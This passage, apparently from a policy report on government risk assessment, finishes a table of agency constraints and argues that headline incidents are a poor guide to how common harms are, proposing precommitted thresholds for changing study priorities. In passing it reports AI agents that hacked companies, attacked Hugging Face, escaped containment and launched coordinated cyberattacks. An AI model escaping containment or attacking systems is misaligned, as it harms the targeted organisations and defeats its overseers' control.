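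| Jurisdiction | Biden's 2023 order could only invite independent regulators to contribute | State officials avoid some weapons risks because they see them as a federal job |
| Secrecy | Britain omits some highly sensitive risks from its public register | Outsiders underestimate how much governments study extreme events |
| Budget | SB 896 gave Cal OES a wider task and no money for it | Cal OES studied fewer sectors as a result |
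| Recent news | Newsom's September 2026 order cites AI agents that hacked companies | Without those incidents, he would not have issued it |

The last inference is the strongest. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked the September order to alarm over rogue AI and noted that it revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the kill switch. Other officials reacted to the same events. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded urgent action after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* called AI an unprecedented threat, citing agents that had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks.

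News can be a good reason to change a study's scope. An escaped agent is evidence about one step toward a larger disaster, and Newsom had asked for evidence in 2024. But news is a poor guide to how common a harm is. A break-in at a well-known company makes headlines around the world, while 10,000 thefts of $300 each, a total of $3 million, may never appear in a newspaper. Secret work on a biological weapon produces no news until it succeeds or the police find it.

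Officials can limit this effect by deciding in advance what would change their minds. The state in the fraud example could commit to studying fraud first unless new tests or incidents pushed its estimate of the catastrophe's probability above 1 in 2,500 a year. After the next incident, its analysts would have to show how far the estimate had moved before anyone shifted the money.
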